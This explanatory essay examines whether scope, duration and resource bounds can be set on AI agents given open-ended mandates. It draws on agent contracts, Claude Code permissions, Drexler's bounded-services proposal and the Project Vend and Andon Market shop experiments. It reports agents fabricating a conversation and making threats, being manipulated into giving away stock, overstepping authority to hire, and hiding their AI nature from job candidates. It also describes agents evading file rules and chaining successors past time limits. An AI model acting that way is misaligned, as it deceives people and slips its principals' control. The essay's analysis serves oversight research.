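# Open-ended standing instructions to AI services: can limits on scope, duration and resources be set and kept?

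## What makes an AI service bounded, and how a standing instruction removes the bounds

A standing instruction keeps an AI system working without a fresh request for each task. "Translate this contract" is an ordinary request because the job is clearly finished once the system has translated the document. "Run this shop" is a standing instruction. Stock needs reordering, customers complain and suppliers raise their prices, so the work is never complete.

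Running the shop takes an AI agent, a system that chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can grant, widen or withdraw its authority. Its mandate is the standing authority and instruction it acts under. A mandate is open-ended if, like the shop's, it has no point at which the task is done. The translation is the work of a bounded service, a term that comes from the technologist Eric Drexler. The discussion forum LessWrong gives his definition as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

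### Scope, duration and resources

Bounds are limits on what an agent may do (scope), for how long (duration) and with what money, computing power and access (resources). Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write such limits down as a formal object, a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O describe what the agent receives and what it must deliver. S lists the skills it may use, so an agent with a contract for data analysis may not call a payment service even if it is connected to one. R sets a budget for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 50 calls to outside services and five dollars. If bᵢ is the budget for resource i and cᵢ(t) is what the agent has used by time t, the contract requires cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i. Using up any one budget ends the contract. T gives a start time and a duration τ, and the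 agent may work only while t − t_start ≤ τ. Ye and Tan also borrow from real-time computing the distinction between hard limits, which stop the work when breached, and soft limits, which let it continue in a reduced form.

The last two parts decide how the work ends. Φ is a list of weighted success conditions, and the agent has fulfilled the contract once the weights of the conditions it meets reach a threshold. Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of Φ, such as an exhausted budget, an expired duration, a cancellation from outside or an unrecoverable error. A translation has an obvious Φ, but nobody can write one for "run this shop" that the agent could meet once and for all. Such a mandate can't reach the first of Ye and Tan's four final states (fulfilled, violated, expired, terminated), so it ends only if somebody has set a limit or steps in to cancel it.

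A standing instruction also removes the other bounds. A request to translate a contract comes with most of its limits already set, because the document fixes the scope and its length roughly determines the resources needed. An instruction like "Run this shop" could cover pricing, hiring, borrowing or opening a second shop, so whoever gives it has to specify every limit separately.

Limiting an AI service in one respect does not limit it in others. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of an agent with a very narrow scope but unlimited duration: it can call a calculator and cannot browse the web, yet it runs continuously in the background of an application with no supervision. Ye and Tan report a case from late 2025 in which an engineering team set four specialised agents to work on research. Two of them got stuck in a loop of asking each other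 for clarification, which lasted eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000. The team had given each agent a specialism but had set no stop condition or budget.

A mandate can also have a fixed budget but no end date. If the agent's actions cost money and it earns none, a single sum of $1,000 will eventually run out and end the mandate, whereas a monthly allowance of $1,000 will never end it. An agent that runs a shop earns money, so it may replenish even a single sum unless its revenue goes to an account it cannot use.

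Some developers have begun to ask for all three bounds at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, proposes a record for each substantial task, with separate fields for the allowed tools, the time limit and the maximum cost. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first proposes a budget of $4,000, the use of one saved travel account for all bookings, and a 24-hour deadline.

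### How a model that answers prompts becomes a continuing agent

A language model takes in text, returns text and does nothing until the next call, so it cannot run a shop or anything else on its own. The software around it makes it a continuing agent, and most of that software is simple.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the innermost part works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and some of them change files on the user's machine. With a login to an ordering system and a payment account, the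 same mechanism could buy stock. The rounds end when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which returns control to the user.

For the work to continue past that point, something other than the user, such as a scheduler, has to start the next round. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, the command "/loop 5m check the deploy" sends the same prompt to the model every five minutes. Developers also use plain scripts to run an agent in a loop, a method Anthropic mentions by its nickname, "Ralph Wiggum".

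The agent then needs some way to know what it did last time. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Stored notes can supply that memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that persist between sessions and that the model can create, read, update and delete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a complete log of events separate from both the loop that calls the model and the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the model runs code. If the loop crashes, a new one looks up the session, reads the log and resumes from the last event, so the agent can continue without depending on any single process.

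The agent can also take over from the user in deciding what comes next. If a Claude Code user leaves out the interval, the model picks one after each round, between a minute and an hour, based on what it has just observed. If the user also leaves out the prompt, Claude Code uses a built-in one that directs the model to continue unfinished work, then look after the current proposed code change, and, if nothing is pending, hunt for bugs or simplify the code. Anthropic limits this default by telling the model not to start new initiatives outside that list and to take irreversible steps, such as deleting something, only to continue what the conversation has already authorised. Even so, the agent no longer stops when nothing is pending, because the prompt directs it to find more work.

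None of these additions requires a better model. The same model can answer a single question or schedule itself to run every twenty minutes, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision developers make, separate from capability.

### A ladder of instructions

Instructions can be ordered by how much they leave for a human to do, from a single request to an instruction to maximise.

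With a **single request**, the user starts the work, checks the result and decides whether to ask for more. The user can let the agent work a little longer alone by setting a stopping condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to raise a web page's score on a quality test to 90 or above and "stop after 5 tries". Whenever the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the score is too low. The user no longer judges when the result is good enough, but the work returns to the user after five tries at most.

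Each run of a **recurring task** ends, but the series continues until the owner stops it, whereas a single request leads to no further work unless the owner asks for it. OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, a guide for users of that personal-agent software, uses the example of a status report that the agent compiles and delivers every Friday at four. The owner still receives each report, with a warning if a figure lies more than two standard deviations from the norm.

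Claude Code's scheduler partly reverses that. A recurring task in a session expires seven days after it is created, when it runs one last time and deletes itself. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. To keep the task going, the user has to create it again. This is a renewal, meaning an act by a human or an automatic process that extends a mandate when it would otherwise end. Users who find renewal a nuisance can move the task to Anthropic's cloud service, where it runs as a routine until someone turns it off.

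A **triggered task** starts when an event occurs, such as a customer filing a bug report or a bank statement arriving. The principal no longer knows how many runs there will be, and outsiders partly determine the number, so a limit on each run does little to limit the total. Mostly exceptions are reported back to a human. In OpenClaw's finance example, the agent processes each new file of transactions without being asked, sends a summary, immediately flags any item above $500 and asks about any transaction it cannot recognise.

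With an **open-ended goal**, such as running the shop, the agent works out the tasks for itself. Only matters that the mandate reserves for approval, or that the agent judges worth raising, reach the principal, so much depends on how well the reserved list is written. OpenClaw advises users to include a clause in every standing order on when to stop and ask, and warns them against granting broad authority on the first day. But a reservation can lapse. In OpenClaw's own social media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has "standing approval". The owner agrees to this loosening before seeing any posts.

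The instruction to **maximise**, such as "make as much money as you can", is at the top of the scale. An open-ended goal can have quiet periods, when the shelves are full and no customer is waiting. An instruction to maximise has none, because any profit could be larger, and every unspent dollar or unused permission is a possible means to more. The economist Herbert Simon argued that agents with limited powers of thought must settle for a good enough result instead of the best one. Ye and Tan build their contracts on that idea, with a threshold of acceptable quality inside a fixed budget. "As much as you can" removes the threshold, so nothing in the instruction itself brings the matter back to a human. The only limits left are outside the instruction, such as an end date, an empty account or an off-switch.

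How often an agent consults its principal is a separate choice. Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and apply all five to one request, for a study of generative AI's economic impact. An operator directs the work throughout. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. So an agent can carry out a single request with almost no human involvement, while the owner of an agent-run shop could insist on approving every order.

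### Instructed bounds and enforced bounds

A limit can be written in the text the model reads, or enforced by something outside the model that blocks actions that exceed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. The user can put a credit card number in the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, or can use a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

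OpenAI's rules on scope are of the first kind. The assistant must keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and must ask for approval if the task needs more. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. Users and developers can widen a particular scope but cannot drop the requirement to have one, because OpenAI places it among the rules that only OpenAI can change. These rules describe how a model ought to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. OpenAI also wants scopes recorded in a form that the platform can check and enforce, which would move part of the limit outside the model.

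Anyone whose words the model accepts as instructions can remove a bound set by an instruction. That includes the principal, the developer, and an attacker who hides a command in a web page the agent reads. The bound can also fail without anyone removing it. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded a tight token budget set in their prompt.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* distinguishes instructions in a prompt, which affect what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the Claude Code program applies and which determine what the model can do. The program first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it. Nothing in the prompt can change the outcome of these checks. The user, however, can switch to a mode that skips nearly all the questions, unless an administrator has disabled it. An administrator's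 managed settings override anything the user chooses, and Anthropic's sample settings file both disables that mode and makes the program ignore users' own permission rules. Whoever controls the settings therefore controls the enforced bounds, and a person working alone controls the settings while also wanting the task finished.

Enforcement also has to cover whatever route the agent takes. A Claude Code rule against reading a file stops the built-in file tools and the common commands for displaying files, but it does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script requires an operating-system sandbox. For the same reason, Anthropic keeps its hosted agents' credentials for outside accounts in a vault that code in the sandbox cannot reach.

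Giving an agent a standing instruction raises two questions. The first is whether the people who design and deploy the agent can set bounds on scope, duration and resources that hold when the task itself has none. The second is whether principals will keep those bounds or loosen them once they get in the way. A good answer to the first doesn't settle the second, because a seven-day expiry that the agent always obeys can still limit very little if the user renews the task every week without looking at it.

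## Drexler's proposal that AI should come as bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could arrive as a collection of bounded services, each built for a task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover whatever people ask for. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. He argued against a picture then common in AI safety research, in which advanced AI arrives as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single agent that can do any task, rewrites itself to become more capable and pursues its own goals in the world.

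Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique, after several months of conversations with Drexler. Ngo points out that Drexler had taken a similar position earlier in his career, when he worked on nanotechnology and advocated a controlled process, atomically precise manufacturing, over self-replicating machines.

### A capable system with a small task

Drexler's standard example is machine translation. Knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology improves a translation, so a translation system could in principle know more than any human, but its task would still end once the text was translated. Drexler supports this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately aims for. The thesis is best known as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a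 terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it equally allows for such a machine to have a small one.

A small goal does not by itself keep an AI system bounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The bounds therefore have to cover time and resources as well as the result. Drexler expects competition to supply them, because customers want results quickly and cheaply. Just as a race car has no room for a load of passengers, a system whose developers penalise resource use and side effects will have fewer parts the task does not need the harder they optimise it.

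As Drexler says, this argument works only for objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope. Optimisation would keep a translation service narrow but broaden a service built to make money, because longer plans and wider access would count as improvements whenever they earned more than they cost.

The definition given earlier, which bounds a service's results, resources and time, comes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah's LessWrong summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler writes only that such bounds are typical of services. A system that runs a shop indefinitely could therefore be an untypical service by Drexler's description, though Shah's definition would exclude it. Ngo complains that a fuzzy notion of "service" has replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI.

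Drexler treats agents as one class of AI product among others and expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world. A self-driving car is an agent in his sense. It makes thousands of decisions without asking its passenger, but its task ends when it reaches the destination. He considers it unnecessary to build agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals.

### Plans that humans choose among

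Drexler argues that planning over years, as in designing a spacecraft, can be provided as a service without an agent that has long-term goals. He works this out for engineering design. One component talks with the clients about what they want, and a second turns the conversation into technical specifications. The core of the system then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, storing useful results in a library for later projects. The clients see the proposals, with explanations, and decide what to build. No component has the job of changing itself or of steering the world towards some future state.

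A planner might still manipulate the people it advises. To prevent this, Drexler distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if the client accepts it*. Let V(a) be the value of following advice a, compared with doing nothing, and p(a) the probability that the client accepts it. A planner giving the second kind of advice maximises V(a) alone, while one giving the first kind maximises p(a) × V(a), so anything that raises p(a) improves its score, including flattery and silence about risks.

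Suppose a cautious plan is worth $80,000 and the client will accept it with probability 0.9, while a better plan is worth $100,000 and the client will accept it with probability 0.5. The first planner, which multiplies value by the probability of acceptance, scores them at $72,000 and $50,000, so it recommends the cautious plan or tries to persuade the client until the better one becomes acceptable. The second, which scores a plan only by its value if accepted, recommends the better plan and gains nothing by pressuring the client. Drexler concedes that competition may favour the first kind, because developers whose income depends on demand for their systems' advice profit from making that advice appealing.

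He also concedes that AI will take over decisions in which speed is decisive, such as missile guidance and financial trading. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow fast action. US planners have worked on nuclear strategy for decades, for example, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

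The nuclear example also shows how much a single human choice can authorise, which is a gap in the proposal. An owner who picks "run the shop and stock whatever sells" from a menu of five strategies has chosen among plans, as Drexler recommends, but has also issued an open-ended mandate. Drexler notes that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances change, but this depends on the owner being careful, because nothing in a planning service enforces it.

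### What a general agent would add

Drexler claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". People value AI systems for what they do, and a collection of services that can develop further services could do anything an AGI could. The AGI would need the same abilities in one opaque system. Separate components are easier to test, and a client can have one criticise another's proposals.

Some of Drexler's critics doubt that separate services would perform as well as a single agent. Shah observes that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from input to output beat systems assembled from hand-designed parts. He expects a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody can build one. Ngo adds that many tasks cannot be divided. He needed to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout writing his critique, and he cannot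 see how to split that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. In emails that Shah published, Drexler replies that the single agent only looks more integrated and efficient because its mechanism is hidden.

Later developments have mostly favoured the critics on this point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, points out that Drexler left out foundation models, large general models that developers train once and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In the post's made-up example, if automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would automate slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later one would cost only $1 billion, so automation would spread quickly.

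A general model can still provide a bounded service, but the shift to general models removes a safeguard. In 2019, Drexler could write that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today, a model that translates contracts can also plan a delivery route, so the scope of the service depends on the instructions and permissions around the model rather than on what the model is unable to do.

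A more serious objection is that even if services can produce everything the economy needs as well as any agent could, an owner who wants to make more money with as little work as possible still gains from an agent with an open-ended instruction to earn it. A service returns its result and waits, so somebody has to decide what to ask for next. The agent chooses its own next task, acts on opportunities at any hour and reinvests the proceeds. It can use the same services the owner would have used, so the owner loses nothing in quality. Better services would not remove the agent's advantage, because somebody would still have to make the requests.

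The pursuit of profit also weakens Drexler's reasons for keeping humans in charge. He argues that people should make strategic choices partly because the criteria may be ambiguous and only the client can weigh a cost against a risk, but profit gives a company a single number to judge by. In a scenario Ngo describes, a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carries it out, so the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It merges the services into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value".

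Drexler accepts much of this. According to Ngo, he agrees that such a system would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than others. In the report, Drexler lists open-ended wealth maximisation over the internet among what bad actors could do with AI, and he warns of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations maximised profit without constraint. He also limits his claim about the value of services, saying he finds it hard to identify *bounded* human goals that anything else would serve more readily. The owner's goal is unbounded, so this defence of services does not cover it.

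### Tool AI and agent AI

The objection goes back to an older debate over whether AI should act or only advise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his explanation that tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, such as travel time. A tool then shows the user the result, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action.

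Branwen argues that people will choose agents because advice is only a substitute for what they want. A traveller wants to arrive without driving. An investor has little use for excellent advice about a stock that is worth buying for only a few microseconds. As Branwen puts it, "we want a money pump spitting cash at us". Advice is also slow, because a human has to act on it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a human accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A human who causes half the delay in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed.

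Amdahl's law also applies to the strategic decisions in Drexler's proposal, though its effect appears more slowly. Suppose an owner takes one day to choose a plan and the services take 30 days to carry it out, so that the owner's choice takes about 3 per cent of the total time. If the services become ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to four days and the owner's share rises to 25 per cent. If they become a hundred times faster, it rises to 77 per cent. Drexler allows for quick gut choices from a menu under time pressure, but a person who chooses that way checks very little.

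"Advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs, offers a test of whether human choice keeps its value. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, while players later picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, more and more wins came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, that the opposing program could exploit. People now mostly prepare openings. The comparison fits businesses only in part, because the rules of chess settle what counts as winning. A shop owner has debts, customers and a reputation to consider as well as profits, and an owner who must answer for a five-year lease has reason to want a say before the agent signs it.

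Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting does not help. It considers only what the agent can do, and leaves out the resources the owner would need to check that the agent only gives advice.

Branwen's arguments are about who carries out an action, which is a separate question from how long a mandate should last. Someone could accept everything Branwen says about speed and still give a trading agent a mandate of 30 days. Speed is a good reason not to require approval for every trade, but an hour's review at the end of each mandate would take up only about 0.14 per cent of the time, so speed is a very weak reason to leave out the end date.

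### A planner joined to an executor

In the discussion under Shah's summary, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai asked why someone could not connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give the pair access to the internet. Dai said Drexler's report argued that AGI would not come before services, but gave little reason to think AGI would be hard to build from them. Dai added that somebody in a hurry could drop the part of the planner that makes plans readable to humans.

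Shah answered that Drexler would not call the combination an AGI agent, because nobody has trained it as a whole towards a long-term goal and its aim depends on what the user asks the planner to do. People could also inspect the plan as it passes between the two parts, or check it against a model of what humans approve of. He granted that this does not clearly solve any major problem. If an owner asks the planner for the most profitable plan and never reads it, the pair differs from an agent only in how it was built.

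The planner may even recommend the connection. *Tools want to become agents*, another short piece from the same debate, considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its controller's resources. The most effective of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to have the AI do the work.

Peter McCluskey, also commenting on Shah's summary, thought Drexler would regard Dai's combination as too dangerous. As he read Drexler, humans should break a goal as broad as "cure cancer" into narrower tasks, and senior decision-makers would restrict access to the most powerful planning services. This relies on responsible organisations getting such services well before anyone else, which McCluskey called one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He also presumed that the services open to the public would not be general enough for random people to assemble into an AGI agent,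 and gave the example of a robot car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. The general models now sold to the public already combine planning and execution, as in Codex and Claude Code.

### Bounded calls and an unbounded total

A combination like Dai's can stay within every bound on a single service while its total cost grows without limit. Suppose that each call to a subservice, an AI service that does one task and stops, ends within ten minutes and costs at most one dollar. An orchestrator, the AI agent that divides up the goal and hands out the tasks, makes one call after another. At ten minutes each, that is 144 calls a day, costing up to $144. The total can reach $4,320 after 30 days and $52,560 after a year.

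If each call costs at most c dollars, n calls cost at most n × c, which is a fixed amount only if n has a limit. Without that limit, the total could still stay finite if the price fell fast enough, for example by half with each call, but real services do not price their work like that. The limit on each call therefore restricts only the rate of spending.

Even the rate is limited only while the calls run one at a time. With a hundred running at once, the same rules allow 14,400 calls a day, at a cost of $14,400. If each call may start two more as it ends, the number running doubles every ten minutes, from one to 64 within an hour and to more than 260,000 within three hours.

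Scope accumulates in the same way. If one subservice writes advertisements, another compares rents and a third fills in forms, together they can open a shop that none could open alone. The one-dollar limit also covers only the cost of running the call. A call that costs 40 cents could sign a five-year lease at $3,000 a month, which would commit the owner to paying $180,000 over the five years, long after the call has ended.

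Drexler accepts that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of agents "up to and including" a unitary AGI. He also expects organisations and AI agents that employ bounded services to go on pursuing open-ended aims such as acquiring resources. Elsewhere, he counts monitoring and upgrading among the tasks that are bounded in scope and duration. For example, a single check on a shop is bounded, but somebody has to keep checking for as long as the shop is open.

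Ngo raises the same difficulty about the service that coordinates all the others, which would probably have to run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would build this service out of bounded services too. But time limits on each service would not by themselves limit how long the coordination lasts. A coordinating service could run for one hour, write notes for a successor and start it as its last act, and each successor could do the same.

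Bounding the whole takes limits that apply to the whole:

- The orchestrator and all its successors need a common end date or a maximum number of calls. With a 30-day limit and one call at a time, the example can cost no more than $4,320.
- Alternatively, a single budget can cover every call, including calls that subservices start, as long as revenue cannot refill it. A budget of $1,000 would pay for at least 1,000 calls, or nearly seven days.
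- Only someone outside the chain may renew the mandate, and the agent may not leave behind scheduled jobs or copies of itself that outlast it.
- Leases, loans and subscriptions need their own limit on total value and on length, because they can outlast the calls that created them.
- The list of permitted actions has to cover what the subservices do together, so that a ban on opening a second shop also rules out doing it in twenty small steps.

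Ye and Tan's contracts could specify the end date and the budget, provided that the orchestrator's contract counts everything its subservices use. Under Drexler's own arrangement, work also stops at the end of each plan until a human picks the next one. This safeguard works only if each plan has an end and the human's choice is more than a formality. Owners of the orchestrators that already run whole businesses don't have to meet either condition.

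### What can be built and what people will choose

Drexler presents his model both as a description of how AI is developing and as a recommendation for how it should develop. He calls it fortunate that the two agree, because developers more readily adopt safety strategies that fit what they are already doing.

Drexler's model holds up well as a claim about what is possible. Foundation models are less specialised than he expected, but they do a great deal of highly skilled work in tasks that end. None of the critics names a task with a natural end that only an open-ended agent could do. They show that a unified agent might do some tasks better or faster, but such an agent could still have a deadline and a budget. The claim needs one amendment: somebody has to set limits on the combination of services as well as on each service.

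Drexler's predictions about people are less secure. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategy, because handing it over would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. But he also thinks people will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and he speaks of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that they will build money-maximisers. These predictions are compatible if they concern different people. The head of a large company has power to lose by delegating, while someone with a laptop and $500 to spare has very little and can try a standing instruction to make money for almost nothing.

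AI companies, meanwhile, are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the website If Anyone Builds It. This is evidence of a market for agents, but it doesn't show how much supervision users give up. The records of coding agents provide more evidence on that.

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler argues for using "open agencies", which people can guide, instead of opaque, unitary agents for consequential tasks that need human guidance as well as AI planning and implementation. This suits an organisation that wants to guide the work, but it gives the money-seeking owner no reason to give up the agent, because that owner is trying to avoid guiding the work. Somebody else, such as the company that hosts the agent or the bank that holds its account, would have to set an end date and a fixed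 budget.

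## AI agents told to run a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, have had AI agents run shops since early 2025. The first shop was an office refrigerator. By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs had put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a boutique with a three-year lease. The companies deliberately gave the agents open-ended mandates and published much of what went wrong.

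### The office refrigerator

Project Vend began as a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of its own models, run it and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it could choose what to sell. The website AI Engineer describes this phase as a month-long trial.

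Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers and asking for help with physical work, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and its employees restocked the fridge. Claudius therefore had wide authority over the business but could not email anyone outside the experiment.

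The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke and Claudius priced below cost.

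Employees also talked Claudius into discounts and free items. One pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The rule was sensible, but nothing outside the model enforced it. A checkout that refused any price below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes, whatever price Claudius agreed to.

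On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after working out that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but considers such behaviour a risk when models work for a long time on an accumulating history. Running a shop requires this kind of work, unlike most single requests.

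### Seven machines and regular reminders

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* records more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the lab's staff intervened regularly.

One agent held a "Happy Hour" at which everything, including special orders, cost a dollar. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It wrote to the lab for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

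The agent had about $1,000 in its account at the time, but it promised nearly 500 times as much, because the account limited only its spending. These customers were mostly amusing themselves, but customers who had paid an ordinary shop for goods might well insist on getting them.

Andon Labs supervised these agents closely. Staff read almost every conversation with customers, and other AI models searched the agents' messages for misconduct. A human reviewer stopped one agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have a million dollars. The lab also sent each agent a scheduled daily message asking it to reflect on its goals. It found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped it resist customers' demands, so the business depended partly on repeating the original instruction.

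Relying on humans caused trouble when they were slow. In one deployment, only the lab's staff could pay refunds, and for a while they did not respond. The agent in charge kept producing useless notes and tasks about a "nuclear" payment crisis. The limit on refunds prevented the agent from giving the money away, but no instruction made it wait quietly.

### New tools and an AI chief executive

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December account of the project's second phase, reports that the shop did better and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, because employees in those offices felt left out.

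Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from each change, but it places procedures among the most effective. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius now had to check both with its research tools, which made prices higher and waits longer but also more realistic. The tools also helped a lot. They included a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, links for collecting payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A separate agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other merchandise, often at a decent profit, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks.

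These judgements are impressions more than measurements. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and number of machines while the business was running, so the results don't show how much each change mattered. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, but by then the employees who shopped there had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

The least successful addition was a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. However, Seymour Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money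 despite Seymour Cash's management.

Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Requiring approval does little to limit an agent if the approver makes the same mistakes. The two agents also kept going when business was quiet. Staff sometimes woke to find that the pair had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer prompts.

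Claudius also remained unsure of its own authority. It offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone told it it had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, another employee persuaded Claudius that a large group of colleagues had backed one option. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

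Payments had a firmer limit, because Anthropic did not give Claudius a payment interface and it had to go through a human to make a purchase. This limit did not protect stock the shop already owned. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine in their newsroom, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

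### Andon Market

Andon Labs wrote in a launch post that running vending machines had become too easy for the best models, so it "decided to make it harder", according to an excerpt in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account and gave an agent called Luna a debit card and the mission of turning a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*.

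Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked through email, a phone line, security cameras and the internet, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It chose the stock, designed the brand, set prices and opening hours, and hired people to do what it could not, such as unlocking the door and filling the shelves. It did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

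The limits on money were fairly loose. dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000, then panicked*, relaying *Business Insider*, gives only two requirements, a profit and a $100,000 cap on fitting out and stocking the shop. Three years' rent adds another $270,000. Reports also differ on the type of card. The Star describes a debit card, which would normally stop working when the account was empty. *Business Insider*, as quoted by Slashdot, called it a corporate credit card, which could put the lab in debt.

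The lease is also a weak time limit. It sets a date by which the founders have to decide whether to go on, but until then they owe rent whether or not Luna is in charge, which gives them a reason to keep the shop open rather than close it.

The staff have firmer protection because Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that the lab qualified this with "For now" in its launch post.

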